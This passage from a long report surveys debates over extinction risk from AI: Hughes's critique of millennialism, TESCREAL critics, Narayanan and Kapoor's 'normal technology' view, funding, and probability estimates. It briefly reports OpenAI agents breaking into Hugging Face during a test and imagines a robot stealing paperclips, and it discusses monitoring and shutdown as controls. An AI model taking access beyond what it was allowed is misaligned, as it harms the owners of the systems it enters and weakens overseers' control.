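Hughes also spoke at that year's Oxford conference, in a talk recorded as *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases* (2008). He gives the full argument in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, his chapter in the book launched there. Millennialism is the expectation that the present world will end and a perfect one will replace it. Hughes finds it in many religions and in political movements that reject religion, and thinks it also affects how people judge technological risks.

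Hughes takes three types of millennialism from Christian theology. Premillennialists believe everything will get much worse before it gets better, and most of them think people cannot change the timetable. Many American evangelicals hold this view, and Hughes compares them with Marxists who expected capitalism to ruin everyone before the revolution. Amillennialists believe the better world has already begun within some institution, such as the Catholic Church or, for its foreign admirers, Stalin's Soviet Union. Postmillennialists think people must build the better world themselves, a belief that inspired both campaigners against slavery and Leninist revolutionaries.

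Each type encourages its own mistakes. Someone who cannot change the timetable has little reason to act. Someone who believes an institution is already perfecting the world may overlook the harm it does, and a movement that has to build paradise may put too much trust in its leaders. Hughes reduces the dangers to four errors:

- **Utopian:** underestimating the danger because things are bound to turn out well
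- **Apocalyptic:** overestimating it because disaster seems certain
- **Fatalist:** believing that nothing people do will affect the outcome
- **Messianic:** believing that one person, group or project has a unique part in saving everyone

Kurzweil combines optimism about machine intelligence with an insistence that technological progress has continued unhindered through wars and depressions, a view that leaves people little to decide. Hughes suspects that apocalyptic fears did practical harm after 2001, when the American government gave bioterrorism more attention than more likely natural threats such as pandemic flu.

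Hughes does not want people to suppress these feelings altogether, because fear can make institutions act. In the late 1990s many people expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000, since older programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and replacements, and very little went wrong. He counts this as a success for apocalyptic anxiety. That is plausible, but some countries that prepared much less also had few failures, so nobody knows how much of the spending was necessary.

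Hughes's test is a kind of "historically informed cognitive therapy". He wants people who feel sure about the future to look for evidence and rival explanations they have ignored, and to ask whether laws or collective action could change the outcome. His warning signs include contempt for ordinary politics, a taste for authoritarian leaders or violence, and a habit of dividing everyone into believers and enemies. He accepts that a belief can show one of the four errors and still be right. People had good reason to be terrified during the Cuban missile crisis, and humanity would be helpless against a nearby gamma-ray burst.

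### The test applied to a warning about superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is an obvious candidate for Hughes's test. Its title is apocalyptic, and the two are far more certain than most researchers who share their concern. That certainty is the book's weakest point under the test. But they have not ignored the other side, as MIRI has published detailed answers to many of the usual objections.

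The book is not fatalist. Its fourteenth chapter is titled "Where There's Life, There's Hope". In *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, Soares argues for an international ban on research towards superintelligence, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed. *AI Ethics*, a discussion of the book from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, says it cannot judge much of the book's argument, but is less optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that a worldwide delay can succeed.

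Yudkowsky was much closer to the messianic error in 1999, when he was recruiting singularitarians, than he is now, when he asks governments for a treaty. The error is perhaps more common today in the AI companies, where some people justify building superintelligence by saying they will do it more responsibly than their rivals.

Hughes accepted military force as a last resort in 2007, so Yudkowsky's willingness to see governments bomb illegal data centres may be less of a warning sign than it looks. Hughes was more worried about movements that give particular scientists or companies a special role in the end of the world, because followers may attack those scientists or companies. Stop AI's reported trouble with one of its own members suggests his worry was justified.

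So the book passes most of the test, but this is not evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and failing would not have been evidence that the danger was imaginary. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places the fear of AI in a long series of predictions, including nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming, and notes that civilisation is still here. That pattern is a fair reason to look harder at the evidence, but a belief's resemblance to religion does not make it false. Flood warnings resemble the story of Noah, and people living beside a river still have to check the water level. Whether companies can control a superintelligence depends on how they build it, and the history of religion is not evidence about that.

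Recent psychological research supports treating pessimism and fatalism separately, as Hughes does. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought divine forces controlled the end of the world were less likely to support preventive measures. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*, on the same study, adds that the study challenges earlier findings that apocalyptic believers simply care less about the future. Believing that divine forces control the outcome seems to discourage action more than expecting the worst does.

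### The Technoprogressive Declaration of 2014

At a transhumanist conference in Paris in November 2014, Hughes tried to turn these ideas into a political platform with the French group Technoprog!, David Wood of London Futurists, and Amon Twyman of the Institute for Social Futurism. They wrote a statement of common principles, which Hughes published the same month (Hughes (2014), in *Technoprogressive Declaration*). The statement opens by calling the world "unacceptably unequal and dangerous" and says people need both technological progress and democracy to escape their present limits.

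Much of it is about finding allies. The drafters wanted to work with trade unions, the unemployed, and campaigners for reproductive rights, drug law reform, disability rights, sexual minorities and digital freedom. They called for much more public research on ageing, with treatments available to everyone, and for rights for all persons, "human or not". They also demanded a guaranteed income, healthcare and lifelong education for every human being. Their demand that regulators approve drugs and devices faster fits poorly with the rest, because they also wanted technologies to be "well-regulated" and did not explain how to speed up approval without making mistakes more likely.

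Near its end, the Technoprogressive Declaration commits its signatories to joining the movements working to reduce existential risk, teaching them about new threats they did not yet take seriously, and suggesting ways technology could help. This is a more modest commitment than the one in the 2009 Transhumanist Declaration. The offer to teach was also a little out of date by late 2014, since Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* that summer and the Future of Life Institute had begun work.

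The signatories did not all want the same kind of politics. The IEET's *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF* presents the Declaration "in a spirit of transcending the traditional politics of Left and Right where possible". Two years later Hughes dismissed efforts to transcend Left and Right, writing that they always end up somewhere on the political map. Transhumanists from 20 countries still united around the Declaration in Brussels in November 2017, according to a press release in dw2's *Technoprogressive declaration*, on Wood's blog.

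### Why the IEET dropped catastrophic risk

Hughes announced on 3 November 2016 that the IEET would drop its work on catastrophic risk, mainly because other people now did it better. In the 2000s, he wrote in the IEET statement, hundreds of organisations already dealt with particular threats such as nuclear proliferation, but hardly anyone studied improbable dangers from future technologies. The IEET had tried to fill that gap. By 2016 Bostrom's institute had put those dangers on the international agenda and helped to launch dozens of projects on AI risk, and Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was doing "excellent work" on nuclear weapons and nanotechnology.

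The IEET dropped its other four programmes for similar reasons. Specialised groups were lobbying Congress for research on ageing and going to court on behalf of animals, and the IEET's readers had never been very keen on Cyborg Buddha. As a small charity with no clear pitch to donors, the IEET was giving up subjects that others had taken over, not judging that catastrophic risk had become unimportant.

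There was also some hostility to work on AI risk. In a passage about jobs, Hughes mentions the IEET's "critique of apocalyptic and anti-political AI risk work", without saying whose work he means. His 2008 chapter suggests the critique was aimed at people who, he thought, exaggerated the danger from AI and expected a few clever programmers to remove it. He wanted voters and governments to decide how to develop the technology and who should benefit.

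"Anti-political" was a reasonable description of much of the field in 2016, when many of its researchers worked on the mathematics of safe AI and asked very little of parliaments. It is a poor description now that campaigners draft treaties and lobby hundreds of legislators. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies have asked the American government to help them pace AI progress. "Apocalyptic" still fits, but it would fit any warning of human extinction, sound or not.

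Hughes wanted the IEET to work on building technoprogressivism into a distinct political movement. In a 2013 survey, readers had been keener on this than on anything except work against ageing. He also thought the political situation made it necessary. He had once expected the main conflict to be over human enhancement, but nationalism was rising across Europe and America, and he felt the moment was "a lot more like 1932". Peter Thiel, a billionaire who had paid for much of the futurist movement, was supporting Trump. Hughes took this as proof that libertarian and fascist kinds of transhumanism needed a visible opponent.

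The first project would be a book of policy briefings like those that large Washington think tanks produce. The IEET would remain non-partisan and would not endorse candidates or particular bills. Hughes admitted that some supporters might dislike the new direction and invited them to say so.

### Lost jobs as a rival priority

Technological unemployment, the loss of work to machines, has been a constant theme at the IEET. If software replaces most of a country's accountants, the savings go first to the companies that own or use the software, and the accountants lose their pay. A basic income, a regular tax-funded payment to everyone whether or not they work, would return some of the savings to them. In 2016 Hughes called the loss of jobs inevitable, but he did not make it the IEET's main focus, because by then political parties and the American president's economic advisers were discussing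 it too.

Lost jobs and extinction do compete for a politician's limited time. Most voters find it easier to imagine losing their work than dying in an AI catastrophe, and a government can start paying a basic income without settling any question about superintelligence. Mass unemployment has not yet arrived, though, so Hughes's word "inevitable" was too strong. If campaigners are right that a superintelligence has even a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, no scheme for sharing its profits would make up for that risk.

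The two priorities also lead to different policies. A long halt to advanced AI would probably delay the automation of work, which suits a union that wants to protect its members' jobs. Technoprogressives want machines to take over the work, provided everyone shares the proceeds. For them, a halt would have the drawback of keeping people in jobs they dislike, which the union would not count against it. Yet both sides need governments that can inspect AI companies, tax them and make them obey the law, so they could support many of the same institutions.

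### The IEET on AI and extinction, 2024 to 2026

The IEET now spends its money mainly on subjects other than catastrophic risk. A bequest from Klaus Otten can pay only for work on the ethics and policy of AI and human enhancement. By June 2024 the IEET had received more than half of an expected million dollars, according to its 2024 progress report. That year it had research fellows on the future of work, human enhancement, and AI and cognition, but none on catastrophic risk. This was the IEET's choice, since the terms of the bequest would have allowed a fellow on extinction from AI.

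Hughes returned to the subject in the IEET's *Are Children the Future?*, the text of a talk he gave in Montenegro in May 2024. He describes how futurism, effective altruism, longtermism and the fear of AI have fused into a "quasi-religious mission" for many affluent people. He also rejects the calculations about future lives that Bostrom made famous, because nobody can know what people in the next century will need or value, or even what kind of beings they will be.

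He therefore reduces the weight of future benefits steadily until it reaches zero in 2100. If only people now alive count, a benefit in 2035 is worth six times the same benefit in 2080. Including people born in the meantime lowers the ratio only to four, because it depends mostly on the assumption that benefits have no weight by 2100.

This is a good reason not to design pensions or schools for the year 2150, but a weaker reason to ignore extinction after 2100, because whatever future people would value, they can't have it if nobody is alive. Hughes also argues that people's duties are to those who already exist. That argument doesn't depend on uncertainty, but anyone who accepts it still has a duty to protect the eight billion people alive now.

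Hughes seems to agree. He calls the work of effective altruists and AI safety researchers "extremely important" and thinks it can be justified without speculating about the far future. He defends most of them against the charge that they are secret racists or servants of big companies. He thinks their biggest error was saying too little about the political changes that would make the future freer and more equal.

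The IEET's journal later published a special issue with papers from the Montenegro conference, which three bioethics centres had organised. The issue's introduction, *Preventing Existential Risks and Other Disasters* (Singer, Rakić and colleagues, 2025), describes the participants' appeal for rich countries to invest "significant resources" in reducing the risk of extinction. The appeal names no sum, but Singer and his colleagues mention Ord's suggestion of 1 per cent of world output and think it would be hard to call that too much. America's share would be about $300 billion a year, more than seven times the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package, and the introduction does not explain what the money would buy. Hughes's article for the issue, *Are Children The Future?*, is largely about birth rates.

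Most of the IEET's May Day newsletter (2026) concerns jobs, basic income, public control of AI and the power of technology companies. In it, the IEET recommends an essay arguing that the left should make AI democratic instead of fighting new data centres. But the IEET also points readers to Bernie Sanders's forum on the existential threat of AI and to a discussion with PauseAI about how to communicate such risks. It advertises a live podcast recording in which Hughes and the philosopher Nir Eisikovits were to discuss AI and existential risk.

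The IEET and London Futurists planned a free two-day conference for September on the wider political programme, called *The Technoprogressive Opportunity*. Hughes was also due to speak about the moral case for "post-nationalism" at a June conference in Paris on existential threats. He had told the Mountain View audience in 2008 that he first argued for a world government thirty years earlier, in a college application essay, and had never really changed his mind.

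## Critics who reject the extinction frame

Hughes dislikes the apocalyptic tone of much AI safety work but considers the work important. Other critics think the focus on extinction is itself a mistake. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace that focus to an ideology descended from eugenics, the movement to improve the human species by controlling who has children. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think it comes from a mistaken view of how technology changes society.

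### Seven movements under one name

Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models. Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. In 2023 the two coined the acronym TESCREAL, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* spells out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that intelligent life will remake itself and spread through space. Rationalism here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason better, not the older philosophical doctrine.

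Gebru and Torres argue that these overlapping movements gave companies the motive to try so hard to build AGI, and that the movements inherited their values from Anglo-American eugenics. They say racist, sexist and ableist attitudes remain widespread among those building AGI, whose systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability.

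The historical evidence is stronger than defenders of the movements usually admit. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less talented people will have more children until too few talented people are left to run an advanced society, though he thought other changes would overtake this one long before it mattered. In 1996 he had sent an email to the extropians' list that claimed Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised for the email in 2023.

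Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, summarised in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025). An engineer can test a bridge because its purpose and load are known, but AGI is supposed to do anything, so nobody can define the tests it should pass. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for particular tasks instead. This is the best part of their case, and it doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. MIRI also worries about unpredictable systems but attributes the unpredictability to the way companies train them.

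Other critics extend the argument from the movements to AI companies. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the AI safety movement's way of assessing catastrophic harm has shaped the frameworks in which leading developers explain how they will handle dangerous models. Companies write these frameworks themselves, without consulting the communities their products affect. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports a blunter criticism, that rich and secure people worry about extinction because it is almost the only harm from AI that would affect them.

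### Gleiberman's Trojan horse

In *Effective Altruism* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". Her account starts with the extropians, whose hostility to government had become an embarrassment by the late 1990s. In 2002 Hughes advised transhumanists to abandon their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and widely available. They could then present their programme as humanitarian work.

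Some presented the goal as a way to save lives. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research against ageing, pointed out that more than 100,000 people a day die of causes that hardly ever kill the young. Bostrom presented it as protection for future generations. In a 2003 paper he calculated that about 10²⁹ possible lives are lost for every second of delay in settling our part of the universe. By the same arithmetic, extinction would mean losing far more, so he put preventing it ahead of speed. Gleiberman argues that the goal stayed the same while the argument for it changed from progress to safety.

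Effective altruism then took the argument to people who had never heard of the extropians. Newcomers learned about malaria nets, and those who became more involved learned that future people matter just as much and are far more numerous. Gleiberman thinks the warnings also protect the technology from criticism, because critics can hardly accuse someone of ignoring dangers he or she has already listed. The public debate moves from whether to build AGI to how to build it safely. She quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI "wiping us out".

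Her list of Open Philanthropy's grants provides some support. In 2017 the funder gave $30 million to OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT and started the race that safety donors had hoped to avoid. It also gave nearly $3 million to an MIT group that maps brains, and more than $8 million for research on rejuvenating old animals' bodies by diluting their blood. It supported the AI researcher Pieter Abbeel on safety grounds, and he later co-founded a company whose robots replace warehouse workers.

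Gleiberman's evidence that the ideas are continuous is good. For example, Toby Ord and Bostrom wrote a paper defending human enhancement in 2006, three years before Ord co-founded a charity for people who pledge part of their income to fight poverty. But the Trojan horse comparison implies concealment, and Bostrom set out his aims openly, in a transhumanist journal and elsewhere. Many people who gave money for malaria nets also never moved on to anything else. Gleiberman says she shares the concern about dangerous technologies, so her objection is mainly to the movement's reasons and remedies.

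### From shared founders to present motives

Shared founders and funders show where a set of ideas came from, but they are weak evidence of why someone holds one of those ideas today. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan distinguishes the premises of a conversation from the beliefs of the people having it. Republicans and Democrats agree that voters should choose their leaders. A medieval peasant would find that agreement remarkable, but it doesn't predict how either party will vote on taxes. Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen likewise agree that AI will transform the world, but they want opposite policies. An effective altruist may fear AI without being a transhumanist.

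The organisation Globaia's digest of the TESCREAL paper notes that not everyone associated with the seven movements holds all these views, and that the paper's claim is about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI. That narrower claim holds up fairly well against Brennan's criticism, but it sits awkwardly with the fact that some of the movements' best-known members now campaign to stop the race. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium.

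People without transhumanist beliefs have also feared extinction from technology, which counts against the claim that those beliefs cause the fear. The atomic scientists organised in 1945, long before the transhumanist movement existed. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that could design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). That was 25 years before the Extropy Institute, so Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are at best half right when they say, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, that today's debates grow out of the science fiction of the 1990s. Geoffrey Hinton came to his fears after a career building neural networks, and some of the biologists who warned about mirror life had been trying to create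 it.

The unions and churches that endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration are a weaker test, since they may care more about jobs and human dignity than extinction. Many biosecurity groups have separate origins but now depend on donors from effective altruism, so their agreement is not fully independent.

The inference about motives therefore fits some of the founders but not the cause as a whole. Soares now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but MIRI's draft treaty would lift the ban once scientists had solved alignment. Someone who never wants superintelligence could support the same treaty for decades before finding that its drafters wanted something quite different. In any case, people's motives cannot show whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

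### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's history. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained much from it only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines. "Normal" does not mean unimportant, and they admit in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title.

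They expect AI to spread in a similar way. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but then missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor had already noticed the infection.

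Narayanan and Kapoor think debates about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, meaning the ability to change the world. Campaigners assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain power, so they worry about its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on denying it power, through audits, monitoring, automatic shutdowns and the security rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. They also expect ordinary caution to eliminate bad systems. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and stole them from a shop, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with a factory.

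"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish this. It compares this risk to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. However, astronomers can measure an asteroid without making a collision more likely, while the observation that resolves the question about superintelligence might be the disaster itself.

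Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, an approach they call nonproliferation. If thousands of products relied on a few approved models, one flaw could expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They prefer resilience, which includes better security for power grids, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledge that the two approaches conflict. Releasing models openly gives defenders better tools if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligence impossible to control.

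In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of AI's effect on jobs but not of its dangers, which he argued justify extraordinary government action. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), explains that slow adoption is no protection against an attacker, who can use a new model without waiting for any organisation to change. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability. Programs that automatically find software flaws have outperformed people for years, and although anyone can download them, they are now used mainly for defence.

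They use "extraordinary" to mean measures that act before any harm is proven, restrict people who did not cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. They regard export controls on chips as modest, and think safety tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they doubt that stricter limits could last, since AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and rivals catch up within months. Sebastian Raschka's calculation in December 2026 that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public ones supports this doubt. The gap is a strong argument against one country acting alone, but a weaker one against MIRI's treaty, which would also restrict the chips that foreign companies use to catch up.

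They concede that resilience has a practical weakness of its own. It requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and utilities to work together, and they think the American government is bad at this kind of coordination.

### How the argument has fared in 2026

The claim about slow economic change has held up well. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. *AI is not normal technology* objects that effects may be gradual at first even if the technology is unlike any before it, though it grants that the policy conclusions may be right anyway.

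Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events is close to failing. They argued that chance limits how well anyone can do. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, AFP reported. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots and found a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. If chance sets the limit, the bots should soon stop improving.

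They also expected AI to far outperform people at relatively few mental tasks, as it has at chess. Mathematics now looks like another such task, given this year's proofs.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. They had argued that risks come mainly from putting AI to use, and that people would trust a system with important tasks only after it had proved reliable in minor ones. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had adopted them. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend stronger security, which might have prevented the break-in if both companies had had it.

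The biggest uncertainty is whether AI will speed up its own development so much that institutions have no time to adapt. In 2025 these critics thought a gradual increase in automation more likely. Salvaggio describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in a year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with coding. METR stressed that the estimate was uncertain. Outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

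The authors now take this possibility more seriously. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework is correct "unless and until" something such as self-improvement breaks with the past. That qualification is honest, but a government relying on the framework would need to know in advance when the exception would apply.

In November they and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation, STABL, partly to look for such warnings. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and still want resilience to become central. They group many AI chief executives with some of the industry's strongest critics, because both expect superintelligence to overpower every institution in its way. In their own first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers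 that AI agents had written.

Narayanan has also suggested that a fully automated cycle of self-improvement is arguably a better target for regulation than computing power. The non-profits suing the AI companies have asked a court for something similar, though the two sides still disagree about almost everything else.

### Who pays for the work

In February 2014 Open Philanthropy listed seven organisations that worked on global catastrophic risks in general, including the IEET and the Lifeboat Foundation. The Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI were the largest, with annual budgets of about $1.1 million each. The Skoll Global Threats Fund made about $10 million in grants in 2011, but mostly for climate change.

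Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, committed more than 300 times either of those budgets to AI safety in 2025, and it expects to commit well over a billion dollars to AI and biosecurity together in 2026. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another long-standing donor to this work. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was also a donor for a short time, before it collapsed in 2022 and its founder was convicted of fraud.

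In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute digital coins then worth about $665 million, according to a 2024 report in *Politico*. Selling so many coins would normally bring in less than their listed price, but the gift still freed the institute from depending on Coefficient Giving.

PauseAI is tiny by comparison. Its undated funding plan lists savings of about €90,000, and almost all its workers are volunteers. With €200,000 it would hire a social media director and a video maker, and with €600,000 it could add directors for campaigns, press and policy.

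This pattern gives Gleiberman's argument some support. The largest donor mostly funds work to make AI safer while companies build it, and people who want to stop those companies have had much less money. But there are other possible explanations, including doubts about whether protests work, and the Future of Life Institute has used its independence to campaign for a prohibition.

### Whose interests the warnings serve

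The suspicion that warnings about AI are a sales technique dates from at least 2017, when critics accused Elon Musk of using them to sell his products or win the AI race. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) replies that Musk donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before the accusation. This is a weak defence, because someone can sincerely fear AI and still profit from saying so, and Musk later founded an AI company.

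Politicians can also use the warnings for another purpose. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Campaigners use the same term for what they want to ban. Sinha thinks panic about rogue machines and utopian hype rest on the same misleading metaphors.

The charge fits company executives better than campaigners. Executives gave up very little by signing the one-sentence statement of 2023. But no company would want a treaty that capped its training runs or a lawsuit to freeze its models, and Anthropic can hardly have welcomed a statement calling it unsafe the day before its shares began trading.

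Fear of AI has nevertheless helped the industry attract founders and money, which has little to do with advertising. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to ensure AGI would be safe, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly to take more care. Open Philanthropy supported OpenAI, and Tallinn and FTX invested in Anthropic. These funders probably meant what they said about safety, but they still helped create two of the leading competitors in the AI race.

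Opponents of regulation make the reverse complaint, that rich donors are buying laws. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding an organisation that placed AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. It also reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

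The money has bought access more reliably than it has changed policy. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. California's governor vetoed the 2024 AI safety bill, which, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, had brought sceptics of catastrophic risk together for the first time. In 2025, AI investors and executives launched their own political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation.

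Donors have had more influence over what people study. A handful of them decide which risks have well-paid researchers. Cremer and Kemp made a similar complaint in *Democratising Risk*. With disclosure rules, a legislator could learn who paid for a report, but not which questions went unstudied because no donor was interested.

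## How likely extinction is, and what the estimates rest on

MIRI argues from a 10 per cent chance of extinction, Shulman and Thornley rely on Ord's figures, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk from misaligned AI may be zero. None of these numbers is a measurement. Researchers have good data on long-standing natural dangers, but for new technologies they have mostly had to ask people what they think.

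### What 200,000 years of survival show

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which rules out a high natural risk of extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this fact to set an upper limit on the risk. It assumes that natural causes have the same small chance, μ, of ending the species each year, so the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). If μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about e^(−14), or roughly one in a million, so the true annual risk is almost certainly lower. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too.

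Over a century, those two ceilings come to about 0.7 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Counting from the first members of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second ceiling to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01 per cent a century.

A species can make this calculation only if it lasts long enough to develop science, so a long record of survival might just reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by adding a second chance event, the appearance of observers able to study their own past, and considering only histories in which it came before extinction. In their simplest model, the ceiling of 1 in 14,000 would rise by only about a fifth even if that event normally took billions of years. If extinction usually came quickly, the few species that developed science would have done so quickly too and would look back on a short past, but humans look back on a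 long one.

The objection holds only if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible because the pace of development evidently varied a great deal. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Evidence from other species is also consistent with an extinction rate below 1 in 14,000 a year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and typical mammal species die out at rates well below that limit.

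The ceiling covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk, so it does not apply to nuclear weapons and applies only partly to natural diseases, which aircraft now spread. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show how easily a man-made risk could exceed it, using President Kennedy's remark that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious ceiling for natural risks. The example is useful, but Kennedy's odds and the one-in-a-thousand figure are both guesses.

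### The Oxford questionnaire and Ord's table

One of the first attempts to collect such guesses was an informal questionnaire at the Oxford conference of 2008. Participants estimated the chance that various dangers would kill a million people, a billion people or everyone before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom published the median answers, which put the chance of extinction from any cause at 19 per cent. Superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology had the highest medians of any single cause, at 5 per cent each.

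People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are likely to take the risk more seriously than most people do. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they advised readers to treat the results cautiously. The high figure for nanotechnology is another reason for caution, since researchers now rarely ask about that risk.

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) are one well-informed person's judgement. He put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, and all the natural risks together at 1 in 10,000, which is consistent with humanity's survival record. He based his estimate of 1 in 10 for AI on two rougher guesses, about a 50 per cent chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity this century and about a 20 per cent chance that they would then lose control of their future.

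Ord warned that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range of about 3 to 30 per cent. He also allowed for people responding to the dangers as they became clearer. Those who quote his table usually leave out both points, and many treat his numbers as estimates of extinction, although the figures also include futures in which people survive.

### The tournament of 2022

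The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, tried to improve on such guesses with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" gave estimates, argued about them in teams and revised them. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than two years ahead.

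According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert ended with a 6 per cent estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 1 per cent. Their estimates were proportionally closer for a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, at 20 and 9 per cent. Because forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked in time to reward accuracy, the organisers paid participants partly for persuasive explanations and partly for predicting what other participants would say.

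The table compares the tournament's medians with the two earlier sets of figures. Ord's column is for existential catastrophe within a century, and the others are for extinction by 2100.

| Cause | Oxford conference, 2008 | Ord, 2020 | Tournament experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
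| Any cause | 19% | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers had hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), that four months of argument barely moved either side. They suspect that participants mostly looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since a wrong answer about 2100 would not embarrass anyone for decades. Those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were.

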